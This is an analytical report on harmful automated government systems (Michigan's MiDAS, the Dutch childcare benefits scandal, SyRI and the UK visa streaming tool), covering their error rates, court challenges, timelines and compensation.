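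New automatic findings ended in August 2015, but the agency kept collecting on the old ones. It took money from Mendyk until July 2016, US$5,984 in total, and agreed to suspend all such collection only when it settled the federal lawsuit in February 2017. If those seizures count as part of the harmful use, the lag is about 40 months instead of 22. MiDAS itself kept running, and in January 2024 the agency's director was still promising that a replacement would be fully working in 2025.

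### The reviews and the 93 per cent

The agency reviewed its past findings mostly because federal officials told it to. WDET's *Levin* (2016) reports that Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, complained in May 2016 that the agency was not complying. In December he publicised the results of the first large review. The agency had re-examined 22,427 findings made by the computer alone and reversed 20,965 of them, or 93 per cent (Associated Press, 2017). There had been about 53,600 fraud cases in the period, so more than half had yet to be reviewed.

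The agency's review had left out cases in which a staff member had been involved. In January 2017 the agency agreed to review those as well and moved Moffett-Massey to other work. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results, from August of that year. They exclude 4,955 cases that had gone through appeals.

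| Findings reviewed | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First batch, computer only | 22,427 | 93% |
| All computer-only cases | 40,195 | 85% |
| Cases with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% |

The well-known 93 per cent reversal rate applies only to the first batch, which was worse than the rest. If that whole batch is included in the 40,195 computer-only findings, the agency reversed about 74 per cent of the others.

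When the agency reversed a finding, it withdrew the accusation of fraud, but the person had not always been entitled to the money. The Talent Investment Agency says that in most of the reversed cases people had been overpaid but had not intended to cheat. An earlier breakdown makes this harder to accept for the cases that staff had handled. In 72 per cent of those reversals, the original finding was based on wages averaged over a quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The Labor Department had since disallowed the practice. Like the averages used in Robodebt, these could not prove an overpayment.

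Staff involvement did reduce the error rate, but 44 per cent is still very high, and one reason is that staff could apply the same logic trees as the software. An examiner opened Cahoo's file in May 2014, for instance, and the finding a year later still rested on her failure to answer the questionnaire. (She admitted in the lawsuit that she had deleted some of the agency's emails.)

Estimates of the number of people wrongly accused depend on which stage of the review they come from. "At least 20,000" comes from the 20,965 reversals known at the end of 2016. The usual figure of 40,000 seems to come from the agency's February 2017 statement that it was reviewing about 50,000 cases affecting about 40,000 residents. Michigan Public's *State says it will pay $20 million to people wrongly accused*, like Carr, gives 40,000 as the number wrongly accused, but in February 2017 the agency had not finished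 checking which residents had been wrongly accused. The final review covered 49,910 people, some with more than one case, and reversed about 44,000 findings. If the reversed findings were spread among people in the same way as all the others, the agency wrongly accused between 32,000 and 35,000 people, plus those who had already won on appeal. David Blanchard, a lawyer in the federal case, had expected more than 35,000.

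By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than US$20.8 million. The state fund that receives fraud penalties and interest had grown from just over US$3 million in 2011 to about US$155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). In December 2016 the legislature took US$10 million from the fund to help balance the state budget.

### Bauserman's claim for damages

The director could end the automatic findings with one instruction. Compensation took much longer because the Michigan courts first had to settle two points of law.

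Grant Bauserman drew benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency accused him of fraud and demanded US$19,910. He protested within the time limit, but on 16 June 2015, before resolving his protest, the agency intercepted his tax refund. On 9 September he sued in the state's Court of Claims on behalf of everyone in his position. Three weeks later the agency voided its findings against him, and it then returned his money. The lawsuit continued because returning the money did not compensate him for the seizure itself. The Michigan constitution forbids the state from taking property without due process, which includes fair notice and a chance to be heard.

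The state replied that Bauserman had sued too late. Someone with a claim of this kind against Michigan has six months to file it or give notice of it. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency*, the Court of Appeals framed the issue as whether the six months ran from the agency's notice or from the seizure. Bauserman's deadline was June 2015 if they ran from the notices of December 2014, or December 2015 if they ran from the seizure. The Court of Appeals ruled for the state in July 2017. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled for Bauserman in April 2019 because the harm in such a case is the loss of property, so the six months start when the agency first takes something.

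The ruling let the lawsuit continue but excluded many of the victims. The suit was filed on 9 September 2015, so the six-month limit ruled out anyone from whom the agency had first taken money before 9 March 2015. That would have included Mendyk, whose money it began to take in May 2014. The rule was hardest on the people MiDAS had harmed first, because they had to notice the seizure, work out its cause and find a lawyer while the system was still little known.

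The state's other defence was that it could not owe damages at all. Michigan's constitution guarantees due process but does not mention compensation for a breach, and the state argued that claimants could already use the appeals in its unemployment law. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, decided on 26 July 2022, four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices rejected this defence. They reasoned that constitutional rights must be enforceable, so courts must be able to award damages when those rights are violated. They allowed exceptions when the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or when another branch already provides an adequate remedy. They found the appeals inadequate because claimants could use them to dispute a decision about benefits, but not to get compensation for losing property without a hearing.

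Justice Viviano dissented, arguing that only the legislature may create a right to sue for money. In his view, a court could still have ordered the agency to stop an unconstitutional practice, so the justices disagreed about damages, not about the power to halt MiDAS. Dana Nessel, the state's attorney general, called the agency's conduct "egregious" when she ran for office in 2018 but continued to fight the claim once elected.

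The Michigan Attorney General's office announced a US$20 million settlement on 20 October 2022, less than three months after the ruling. The case had not gone to trial, and the Supreme Court had decided only that the claim could proceed if the allegations were true. The Court of Claims gave final approval on 29 January 2024, about eight and a half years after the system was switched off. According to the Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024), payments would be made within the first quarter of that year.

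About 3,200 people shared the settlement, according to Bridge Michigan, so the average was US$6,250 each before legal fees. Their lawyer, Michael Pitt, said they would all receive more than they had lost, and that those who had suffered a traumatic event because of the accusation would receive extra. The recipients were fewer than one in ten of the people the agency had wrongly accused. Besides the March 2015 cut-off, the terms required an automatic fraud finding and an actual seizure, and in many cases the agency had never collected anything.

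### The case against the contractors

In a separate federal lawsuit that began in 2017, Cahoo and four others sued three contractors, including FAST and CSG, and 19 members of the agency's staff. FAST and CSG argued that they had not caused the harm, because the agency alone had set the rules. The district court found in 2020 that both firms had worked closely enough with the agency for the case to continue. In 2021 it rejected the argument that the claims should be dismissed for lack of evidence that the firms had caused the injuries. It also refused to let the plaintiffs represent a wider class, so a win would have compensated only a few people.

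In June 2023, a federal appeals court ruled in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) that the last two officials in the case, Moffett-Massey and Geskey, were immune from liability. American officials are personally liable for a constitutional violation only if earlier law had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. The four remaining plaintiffs had each received a questionnaire, notices and a chance to appeal months or years before they lost any money, and the court knew of no precedent that clearly prohibited such a procedure. The court did not decide whether the procedure was constitutional. The claims against FAST and CSG were still pending then, nearly eight years after the automatic findings had ended.

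## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, working parents can claim an allowance from the tax authority towards childcare costs. For most of the 2010s, the authority reclaimed whole years of the allowance over small mistakes and treated many of the parents as fraudsters. Software helped choose whom to check, but the debts were large because of a rule that officials adopted in 2009 and the highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. The Dutch authority sought and won court rulings on its method, whereas Australian officials had settled cases to keep theirs away from judges.

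A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath in November 2020. Its report, *Unprecedented injustice* (House of Representatives, 2020), describes in detail what they knew and when.

### All or nothing

The childcare allowance has existed since 2005. Its size depends on the parents' income and childcare costs, and parents with lower incomes receive more. All parents must pay part of the bill, called the personal contribution. The authority pays the allowance in advance, based on the parents' own estimates. Until 2011 its computers were so inadequate that it could check a claim only after paying it, sometimes five years later.

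In 2009 the authority suspected fraud at several large childminding agencies, firms that connect parents with childminders. Some offered "free" childcare, for which parents paid little or nothing themselves. The authority asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, how to treat these parents. He advised reviewing each case and setting a lower allowance. He also thought it "arguable" to set the allowance provisionally at zero, as long as parents could then show what they had paid. The authority chose to set it at zero, and later did the same to parents who had made administrative errors, such as leaving out a signature.

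Suppose a year's childcare costs €11,000. The allowance covers €10,000 and the parent should pay the other €1,000, but she can prove payment of only €900. Marseille, a law professor, gave the committee a similar example.

| Treatment of the missing €100 | Parent repays |
|---|---|
| Reclaim the missing contribution | €100 |
| Cut the allowance by the missing share of the contribution, 10 per cent | €1,000 |
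| All or nothing | €10,000 |

Marseille was convinced that the courts would have accepted the 10 per cent cut. Under the all-or-nothing approach, a parent with €100 missing has to repay the full €10,000 allowance, even though the money has already gone to the childminder. If she makes the same mistake three years in a row, she owes €30,000.

Parents who could not pay could normally ask for a repayment plan based on their means. After they had paid for two years, the authority stopped demanding the rest, though it could deduct the remaining debt from their benefits and tax rebates for another three years. But it refused these plans to anyone it suspected of "malice or gross negligence". These parents had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, which comes to €417 a month on a debt of €10,000 and €1,250 on €30,000. If they fell behind, the authority could seize their cars or force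 the sale of their homes.

Between 2012 and 2019 the authority applied this label to 25,000 to 35,000 people. A later sample suggested that, by the standards of 2020, the label was unjustified in 94 per cent of cases. That figure includes cases in which officials had failed to record a proper reason or to tell the parent what it was, so, like Michigan's 93 per cent, it does not mean that these people owed nothing. A memo from February 2016 proposed clearing 7,000 requests for repayment plans by automatically applying the label to parents who owed more than €3,000. The committee did not know what became of the proposal.

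### The risk score

A new computer system in 2011 let the tax authority check more claims before paying them. In spring 2013 the media reported that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to claim housing and healthcare benefits. Frans Weekers, the state secretary (junior minister) responsible for the tax authority, promised parliament more checks.

A risk-classification model selected suspicious applications for officials to check by hand. Unlike Robodebt and MiDAS, it used machine learning, based on past correct and incorrect applications and several dozen indicators. It was separate from SyRI, another Dutch fraud-detection system. Officials could ask selected families for more documents. This was dangerous for families because few have perfect records, and a single gap could cost them a year's allowance.

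One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory and had lasted at least from March 2016 to October 2018. The tax authority also admitted giving 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*. Prosecutors decided in January 2021 that they could not bring discrimination charges against the tax authority or its officials, as Dutch News' *Ministers face fresh accusations of misleading MPs over child benefit scandal* (2021) reports.

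The score also depended on human suspicions. In February 2014, managers decided to add another source for selecting risky claims: the files of a special fraud team whose methods were poor.

### The fraud team and the Dadim agency

The authority had set up the team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, in August 2013 to catch people who organised large-scale fraud. Its investigations rarely led to prosecutions, but the authority often stopped payments to the suspects' customers.

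The best-known investigation, CAF 11, concerned a childminding agency called Dadim. It began with two tips from a municipal health service in 2011, not with the risk score. The team visited childminders in late 2013, and on 10 April 2014 managers decided to stop the allowances of about 302 parents. Inspectors did not visit the agency itself until May. After consulting investigators and prosecutors, officials concluded there was no evidence of fraud at Dadim.

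The authority nevertheless demanded large numbers of documents from the parents. It then confirmed the stop to benefits in almost every case and reclaimed the money it had paid for 2012, 2013 and 2014. Its letters did not say which documents were missing or wrong, so parents could hardly explain their objections. Some objections went unanswered for two years.

Senior officials knew that innocent people would suffer. Hans Blokpoel, who oversaw the team, told colleagues in February 2014 that 80 per cent of the people it dealt with were "bad" and 20 per cent "good". He later admitted he had no evidence for these numbers. The managers accepted the method and added an item to their action list to tell politicians about the 20 per cent. The item stayed on the list for a long time and then disappeared, and no document shows that anyone carried it out.

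The authority also had a financial motive, because it received €25 million a year for extra checks and had to recoup the money by cutting the number of benefits awarded in error. In December 2018 a new director had to put off 1,950 objections from parents for another six weeks, because her staff had spent the previous months on checks to meet the target.

### Warnings inside the government

By the definition used for the other cases, the first warning is the State Advocate's advice of 2009, though it was a weak one because he called the strict reading arguable. Weekers received a plainer warning in October 2012, when officials told him that many of the parents at De Appelbloesem, one of the agencies under suspicion since 2009, would have to repay about a normal annual salary. On 17 December he approved a plan to reclaim only the unpaid contributions. Two days later the highest administrative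 court upheld the authority's strict approach in another parent's case. His officials then told him that this approach was his only legal option, and he gave up the plan.

The tax authority, under the finance ministry, ran the childcare allowance, while the Ministry of Social Affairs set the policy. In August 2013 officials at Social Affairs told their minister, Lodewijk Asscher, that full repayment was a very harsh penalty for parents who had not known the rules. Parents with debts ranging from about €8,000 to more than €30,000 also wrote to him. He replied that he could not intervene in individual cases.

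In late 2014 the tax authority's officials proposed changing the law so that parents would repay only the contribution. Eric Wiebes, who had succeeded Weekers, agreed and promised to call Asscher if Social Affairs resisted. It did so in January 2015, but nobody told Wiebes, and he never called. Asscher testified that his officials had never shown him the proposal.

The authority also had an accurate internal account of what had gone wrong with CAF 11. Palmen, a newly appointed legal expert whom it had asked to examine the case, concluded in a memo of 13 March 2017 that the authority had acted reprehensibly and should compensate the parents. Managers discussed only the procedure for dealing with the memo, and went on asking each parent for documents. Parliament did not receive the whole memo until 4 December 2020, almost 45 months later, after its main passages had been read out at a public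 hearing. NL Times cites a report by the broadcaster RTL that, after a meeting in 2019, junior officials suggested leaving a memo unfiled so that it would not come up in parliamentary questions or freedom of information requests, and that their superiors did not object.

### Why the courts did not help

One division of the Council of State advises on bills, and another is the highest court for disputes such as these. In 2004 the advisory division recommended a hardship clause, which would have let the tax authority depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, in effect because exceptions would disrupt the authority's routine processing.

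The judicial division then held that the statute required all or nothing. This left the parents with almost no argument, because judges can review whether an official's decision was proportionate only if the official had a choice. A judge who thought the law fixed the amount would treat a €10,000 demand over a missing €100 as parliament's decision, and Dutch judges traditionally defer to acts of parliament. Some lower courts read the law more leniently, as Rotterdam did in 2013, but the Council of State consistently overruled them.

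The authority now cited the court, the court cited the statute, and ministers cited both. The rulings made it harder for officials with doubts to change course.

Winning one case did not solve the problem either. In March 2017 the Council of State ruled that the authority had broken the rules on suspending payments when it stopped a CAF 11 parent's allowance. The parent's lawyer, González Pérez, expected talks about compensation, but the authority sent her another request for information. Australia's Human Services treated its tribunal defeats in much the same way.

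On 23 October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position, ruling that the authority had discretion over how much to reclaim and had to avoid disproportionate consequences. Parliament had not changed the relevant law, so the court could have adopted this reading earlier. Verfassungsblog (2021) also stresses that the change came only after years of strict application. In 2021 the Council's president acknowledged that the court had focused too much on legal consistency and had failed to do justice to people's circumstances, and the court apologised to the parents. That November the head of the data protection authority accused the court of discrimination, according to Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021).

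### What parliament did

Parliament had passed the law without a hardship clause and without discussing what large repayments would do to families. But in November 2010 the lower house asked the government to recover money from fraudulent agencies rather than from parents who had acted in good faith. Ministers replied that the parents were responsible and could sue the agency, De Appelbloesem, which had been bankrupt for six months.

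The Bulgarian case made members of parliament tougher on benefit fraud, and within six months of debating it, both chambers had unanimously passed a stricter law. The Council of State's advisers had warned that the haste could prevent proper scrutiny and that the bill would weaken claimants' access to justice. In 2014 the lower house rejected a call for an independent examination of the repayments. It later voted down a motion to limit what another agency's victims had to repay to the contributions.

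When MPs did begin to ask questions, they often got poor answers. In September 2017 the MP Pieter Omtzigt asked whether any parents had suffered unnecessarily. Wiebes told him there was no evidence that they had, a reply he later called "idiotic". The government also withheld documents, saying they contained officials' personal opinions. Renske Leijten, who campaigned with Omtzigt, argues that officials systematically missed the warning signs (Dutch News, *Renske Leijten*, 2020).

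Parliament's weakness was most harmful at the start, when members could have required the authority to consider hardship. The court's weakness lasted longer and probably prolonged the affair more. Weekers had already approved a milder plan, but he abandoned it because of the ruling of December 2012.

### How the rule ended

González Pérez took her clients' complaints to the National Ombudsman, who twice referred her back to the authority. He opened an investigation in November 2016. His report of 9 August 2017 described the disproportionate treatment of 232 families in the CAF 11 case and recommended an apology and compensation. It was much better than the Robodebt report his Australian counterpart had published four months earlier. But because the Dutch report dealt with one agency, ministers and senior officials saw the case as an isolated failure. They also believed they had already fixed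 it, since the authority had ended the group stops in 2016. Menno Snel, who succeeded Wiebes in October 2017, declined to offer the families general compensation.

González Pérez had also approached Omtzigt. Otjes recounts in *The Dutch government has been rocked by scandal* that Omtzigt and Leijten kept asking questions and that the newspaper *Trouw* and RTL examined the cases. The journalists' questions led officials to look again at the grounds for CAF 11. On 4 June 2019 Snel learned that these grounds were too weak and that the authority had wrongly treated the parents as potential fraudsters. He still let the authority continue compulsory collection in similar cases until parliament insisted on a suspension in early November.

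On 9 October Snel and his colleague at Social Affairs decided to replace the all-or-nothing rule with proportionate amounts. The court reversed its position two weeks later, and the new rule took effect on 25 December.

| Date | Event | Time until October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | State Advocate's advice; authority adopts all or nothing | about 10 years |
| August 2011 | Council of State has upheld the strict approach by now | 98 months |
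| December 2012 | Ruling that ends Weekers's milder plan | 82 months |
| April 2014 | Decision to stop the CAF 11 allowances | 66 months |
| March 2017 | Palmen's memo | 31 months |
| August 2017 | Ombudsman's report | 26 months |
| June 2019 | Snel accepts that the CAF 11 parents were wrongly treated | 4 months |

At least eight years, and probably closer to ten, therefore passed between the first harm and the stop. Ministers made their decision before the court ruled, but the pressure to stop still came from outside the authority. It had had Palmen's memo for more than two years, and acted only when reporters and MPs kept pressing.

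### The algorithm, the law or the people

The dates do not fit very well with the common description of the affair as the work of an algorithm that accused parents of fraud. Officials adopted the all-or-nothing rule in 2009, years before the extra checks of 2013, and the CAF 11 investigation began with tips from health inspectors. Officials also labelled parents grossly negligent, often without a second person checking.

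However, the House of Representatives committee could hardly have blamed the software. Its terms of reference excluded blacklists and risk profiles that used nationality, because the data protection authority was investigating the use of nationality. The committee's emphasis on ministers, judges and the law is therefore weak evidence that the risk score did little harm.

The all-or-nothing rule probably explains most of the financial damage, and the biased score helps explain why the damage fell so heavily on families with a foreign background. If the authority had picked parents at random but kept the rule, it would still have ruined people over small mistakes. With the biased score and a proportionate rule, it would still have discriminated against foreign nationals, who would have faced more checks and delays, but a missing €100 would have cost them far less than €10,000.

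Lawyers disagree about whether the statute required the rule. It requires people to repay in full any benefit they were not entitled to, and Marseille called this provision fairly strict on a first reading. But he thought the authority had always had some leeway in setting the entitlement. Another professor, Zijlstra, thought the court's rulings had left almost no legal room for a milder policy. Michiel Scheltema, a former government adviser on administrative law, argued that the authority should have changed its interpretation before the court did, because it was better placed to judge the consequences. The court's reversal in 2019 supports Marseille on the wording of the law, but it does not prove that the same judges would have accepted a milder reading in 2012.

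### Three inquiries and a resignation

The House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service* describes three parliamentary inquiries. The first began in March 2020 and studied problems at several public agencies, including the tax authority and the office that issues driving licences. The second, which questioned ministers that November, reported on 17 December 2020 that the administration, the legislature and the courts had all breached basic principles of the rule of law.

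Snel had already resigned in December 2019. Asscher stepped down as leader of the Labour Party on 14 January 2021, and the whole cabinet resigned the next day. The harmful rule had been gone for more than a year by then, so the cabinet's resignation was about accountability. That accountability was limited, since most ministers stayed on as caretakers until the election, and Otjes found no sign in the polls that the affair had hurt the prime minister, Mark Rutte.

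Parliament also asked the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's body of constitutional experts, why the checks on power had worked so badly. In its *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021), the commission called the shortcomings serious and systemic and pointed to similar failures in Norway and Ireland, but thought that the rule of law had eventually worked. The outcome supports that view, but parents had to wait most of a decade for it.

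The third inquiry examined thirty years of fraud policy, including parliament's part in it, which the second had not been asked to judge. Eight MPs took part in the hearings, but after new members took their seats in December 2023, only three were left to finish the report, the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to people and justice"), which they presented on 26 February 2024. Their main conclusion was that all three branches of government had been blind to their unjust treatment of citizens, according to the House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*. They found that several public services had recorded nationality as a risk factor. Dutch News reports that they also blamed the press for exaggerating the Bulgarian case and warned that the same thing could happen again at any moment.

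### Compensation

The CAF 11 parents were paid first. Snel had waited for an outside committee's advice, partly because ministers feared setting an expensive precedent. The committee reported in November 2019, and 280 of the 287 parents had received compensation by 24 December.

The government promised €30,000 to each victim. In early 2021 it expected about 9,000 affected families, whose payments would have totalled €270 million. By a later estimate, the authority had wrongly treated 26,000 parents as fraudsters, and paying each of them €30,000 would cost €780 million. By April 2021 officials had wrongly rejected the applications of at least 400 families, according to Dutch News.

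Thousands of people were still waiting for redress in February 2024, more than four years after the rule ended. Money could not undo the harm to some of them. Social workers had taken more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes. Jurgen and Gerda Deceuninck, the first witnesses at the third inquiry, were still fighting to get their children back from foster care when the inquiry published its report (Dutch News, *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress*, 2024).

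## Two systems challenged before errors were proved: the Dutch SyRI and the UK visa tool

Victims of Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch childcare rules could each point to a wrong debt or a false accusation. In 2020 campaigners ended two other systems without proving a single wrong decision. The Dutch government used one, SyRI, to look for likely fraudsters. The Home office, the British interior ministry, used the other to sort visa applications by risk. In both cases the campaigners argued that the method itself violated people's rights, an argument that can be made, at least in theory, from the day a system starts.

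### How SyRI worked

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, linked the files of different public bodies to find signs of fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. It had a legal basis from January 2014. The Hague District Court ended it with the judgment *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* (2020), which sets out the procedure.

To start a SyRI project, two or more public bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, asked the minister of social affairs to run it. The law allowed them to pool 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts and benefits. The court found it hard to imagine any type of personal data that was not eligible.

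An agency that handles data for municipalities merged the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes. Software then compared the coded records with a risk model. A person scored points for each indicator they matched, with more points for rarer indicators, and a total above a fixed cut-off was a potential hit. One published example of a suspicious pattern was a person who had several lock-up garages in a neighbourhood and registered several vehicles in a short time.

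The agency decoded the potential hits and sent them to an analysis unit in the ministry's inspectorate, where staff removed those they thought were false. For the rest, the minister issued a risk report, a notice that the person was worth investigating. The bodies in the project received the report, and the police and prosecutors could ask for it. It could stay in a register for two years.

The inspectorate had validated only one risk model, which it designed for whole neighbourhoods. The state confirmed in court that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts". Five projects started from 2015 onwards, in places such as Rotterdam, Capelle aan den IJssel and Haarlem. Officials were already matching data before the law existed. In a 2005 project, they compared water use with living arrangements in 65 municipalities to check on people receiving social assistance.

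The government kept the risk model, its indicators and the data used in each project secret, arguing that people who knew the indicators could change their behaviour to avoid detection. It had to announce each project in the official gazette, but it did not have to tell residents that it had searched their files. Someone who was the subject of a risk report could find out only by asking to see the register.

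### The judgment of February 2020

A coalition of civil rights groups sued the state in March 2018. It relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with private life only if the interference has a basis in law, serves one of the aims the article lists and is necessary in a democratic society.

Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life, so the court had to decide how seriously. It thought a risk report affected people significantly, even though the report had no legal effect and officials could not impose a penalty based on it alone. This was because the report could stay on file for two years and be passed to the police without those people knowing.

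The court left open whether the law was clear enough to count as a proper legal basis. It sided with the government on the law's aim. The state put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion, and the claimants did not contest these figures. They argued instead that SyRI's projects had produced nothing. The court replied that a state need not prove beforehand that such an instrument works.

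The court ruled that the law did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy. The state pointed to its safeguards, including a closed list of data, coded names, a human check and limits on storage. The court could not tell whether they were adequate, because that depended on the secret model. For example, public bodies were supposed to supply only the data a project needed, but nobody could judge what was needed without knowing which indicators the model used. Staff removed false hits by a standard that no outsider had seen, and a person who was the subject of a risk report would not know what to rebut.

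The court also saw a risk of discrimination, because a model applied to so much data, in poor districts only, could link fraud to low income or an immigrant background. It found that here too nobody could verify whether the government had dealt with the risk, though it did not find that SyRI had made such links. The state called the software a "simple decision tree" but disclosed nothing that would let anyone check even this basic description.

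Under the judges' reasoning, a risk model could stay secret if other legal safeguards compensated for the secrecy, most obviously an independent review before each project. The law required no such review. Each body assessed its own data, and the steering group that advised the minister consisted of organisations with an interest in catching fraud.

On 5 February 2020 the court declared that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect. It refused to order the state to publish the models or destroy the data it had collected. It also left in force a separate section of the law that let the same bodies exchange data for joint fraud projects.

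Secrecy had helped to prolong Robodebt, because claimants never heard of the tribunal rulings in other people's favour. The government lost the SyRI case because of secrecy, since the legal question was different. A claimant who has to prove an error needs the agency's records, but under Article 8 the state had to justify the intrusion, and it had chosen to withhold the evidence that might have justified it.

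### The visa tool and its feedback loop

The Home Office had used its "streaming tool" since 2015, according to Personnel Today's *Home Office scraps racist immigration algorithm*. The tool rated each application red, amber or green. *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge*, published by Monckton Chambers, the chambers of the claimants' barristers, says that the tool gave people with "suspect" nationalities higher risk scores. Officials then examined their applications more sceptically, took longer over them and were much more likely to refuse them. Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office admitted it had a list of riskier countries but would not publish it.

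The claimants also alleged a feedback loop, in which refusals raised a nationality's risk rating and the higher rating led to more refusals. In an invented example, two countries each send 1,000 equally qualified applicants a year. Officials refuse 8 per cent after a quick check and 14 per cent after a long one, because a longer search turns up more gaps in the paperwork. The tool rates a nationality red if officials refused more than 10 per cent of its applicants the year before. In the first year, before there are any ratings, officials happen to refuse just over 10 per cent of applicants from country A and just under 10 per cent from country B. Country A is then rated red, so its applicants get the long check. Officials refuse 14 per cent of them, which keeps the rating red, while country B's applicants get the quick check and only 8 per cent are refused.

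| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in year 1 | 110 | 90 |
| Rating for year 2 | Red | Green |
| Refusals in year 2 | 140 | 80 |
| Rating for year 3 | Red | Green |
| Refusals in year 3 | 140 | 80 |

A chance difference of 20 refusals has become a permanent difference of 60, which makes country A look as if it was risky all along. Every one of its 140 refusals might still be correct under the visa rules, in which case an auditor who checked them one by one would find nothing wrong. The outcome is unfair because about 60 of country B's applicants had similar gaps in their paperwork and got their visas.

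In June 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, applied for judicial review with the help of Foxglove, a non-profit that brings cases about technology. They argued that the tool discriminated in breach of the Equality Act 2010 and was irrational under the common law (UK Human Rights Blog, *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review*, 2020). They asked the High Court to declare it unlawful and suspend it until a "substantive review" was complete, according to Trendall's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020).

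The case never reached a hearing. On 3 August government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool, and it did so on 7 August. Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020) reports that the department said it had already been reviewing the tool and did not accept JCWI's allegations. By the test applied to Robodebt, the stop still counts as external, because the Home Office had used the tool for about five years and dropped it within two months of the claim.

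### What a rights claim needs

Both claims could succeed without a count of wrong decisions. The Dutch coalition had to show that the law allowed a serious intrusion without adequate safeguards, and the British claimants had to show that the tool treated people worse because of their nationality. This was a large advantage, because a count would have been hard to produce and might have been misleading. If officials search for fraud only in poor districts, they will find it only there. Lighthouse Reports' *Automating Distrust* quotes a document in which a Dutch data protection officer made this point about later neighbourhood projects: "We will find fraud here because we have looked".

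The claimants had to know that the system existed. People learn of an unlawful debt when the letter arrives, but a red rating or a search of linked files gives them no such notice. Redden and colleagues found that governments mostly do not tell the public where they use automated systems. SyRI was unusually visible because it had its own statute. *The SyRI Victory* (Hendrickx and Wisman, 2020), written by members of two of the groups that sued, reports that the Dutch data protection authority and the Council of State both objected to the breadth of the plans before parliament approved them with no votes against. By the definition used for the other cases, the first warning came before the first project under the new law.

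Standing, the right to bring a case, was a harder obstacle. Two well-known writers joined the Dutch lawsuit as individuals, but the court rejected their claims because they could not show that SyRI had processed their data, and the law did not require the government to tell them. The case could proceed because Dutch law also lets organisations sue to protect a general interest, such as privacy, without presenting a victim. In a country without such a rule, the secrecy that made SyRI unlawful might also have prevented anyone from challenging it in court.

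Money and local support also helped the claimants. Hendrickx and Wisman call the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports digital rights cases, indispensable for its funding and contacts. The country's largest trade union joined the case in 2018, after one of the writers appeared on a talk show. Its volunteers campaigned in the Rotterdam neighbourhoods concerned. The mayor of Rotterdam stopped the city's use of SyRI in July 2019, seven months before the ruling. The court ordered the state to pay the claimants' costs, which it set at €3,250.51.

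| | SyRI | Visa tool |
|---|---|---|
| First use | 2015, under its own law | 2015 |
| Claim filed | March 2018 | June 2020 |
| Formal end | 5 February 2020 | 7 August 2020 |
| From claim to end | 22 months | About 2 months |
| From first use to end | About 5 years | About 5 years |

Both systems therefore lasted about as long as Robodebt, even though the legal arguments against them had been available from the start. People bringing a rights claim don't have to wait for proof of error, but somebody still has to discover the system, find a claimant who qualifies and pay the lawyers. In principle, the Dutch coalition could have sued in 2014, and if the case had taken the same 22 months, SyRI could have ended by late 2016.

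Rights claims also do little for people a system has already harmed. The Dutch court did not identify anyone whom a risk report had wrongly exposed to investigation, so it had nobody to compensate. The British claim sought a declaration that the visa tool was unlawful and a halt to its use, and a win would not in itself have reopened past refusals.

### What came back

SCL's *Home Office to change “visa-streaming” algorithm* (2020) reports that JCWI called the outcome the UK's first successful court challenge to an algorithmic decision system. But no judge had ruled on whether the Home Office may rate applicants by nationality, so opponents of the next such tool have to argue the point from the beginning. The Home Office had agreed only to suspend the tool "pending a redesign", in which it would consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality. Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge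 forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm* quotes a final date of 30 October 2020, apparently for the new process. It is unclear whether that process still relies on nationality.

The Dutch campaigners did get a judgment, which at first seemed to have wide effects. Hendrickx and Wisman report that the national employment agency began to review its own fraud systems and that many municipal councils questioned theirs. The junior minister Tamara van Ark told parliament in a letter of 23 April 2020 (Rijksoverheid, *Kamerbrief naar aanleiding van vonnis rechter inzake SyRI*) that the government would not appeal, partly because SyRI had not proved its worth. No projects were running by then, and nobody had requested one for some time. She also wrote that she wanted to develop a new instrument and keep the joint fraud teams going.

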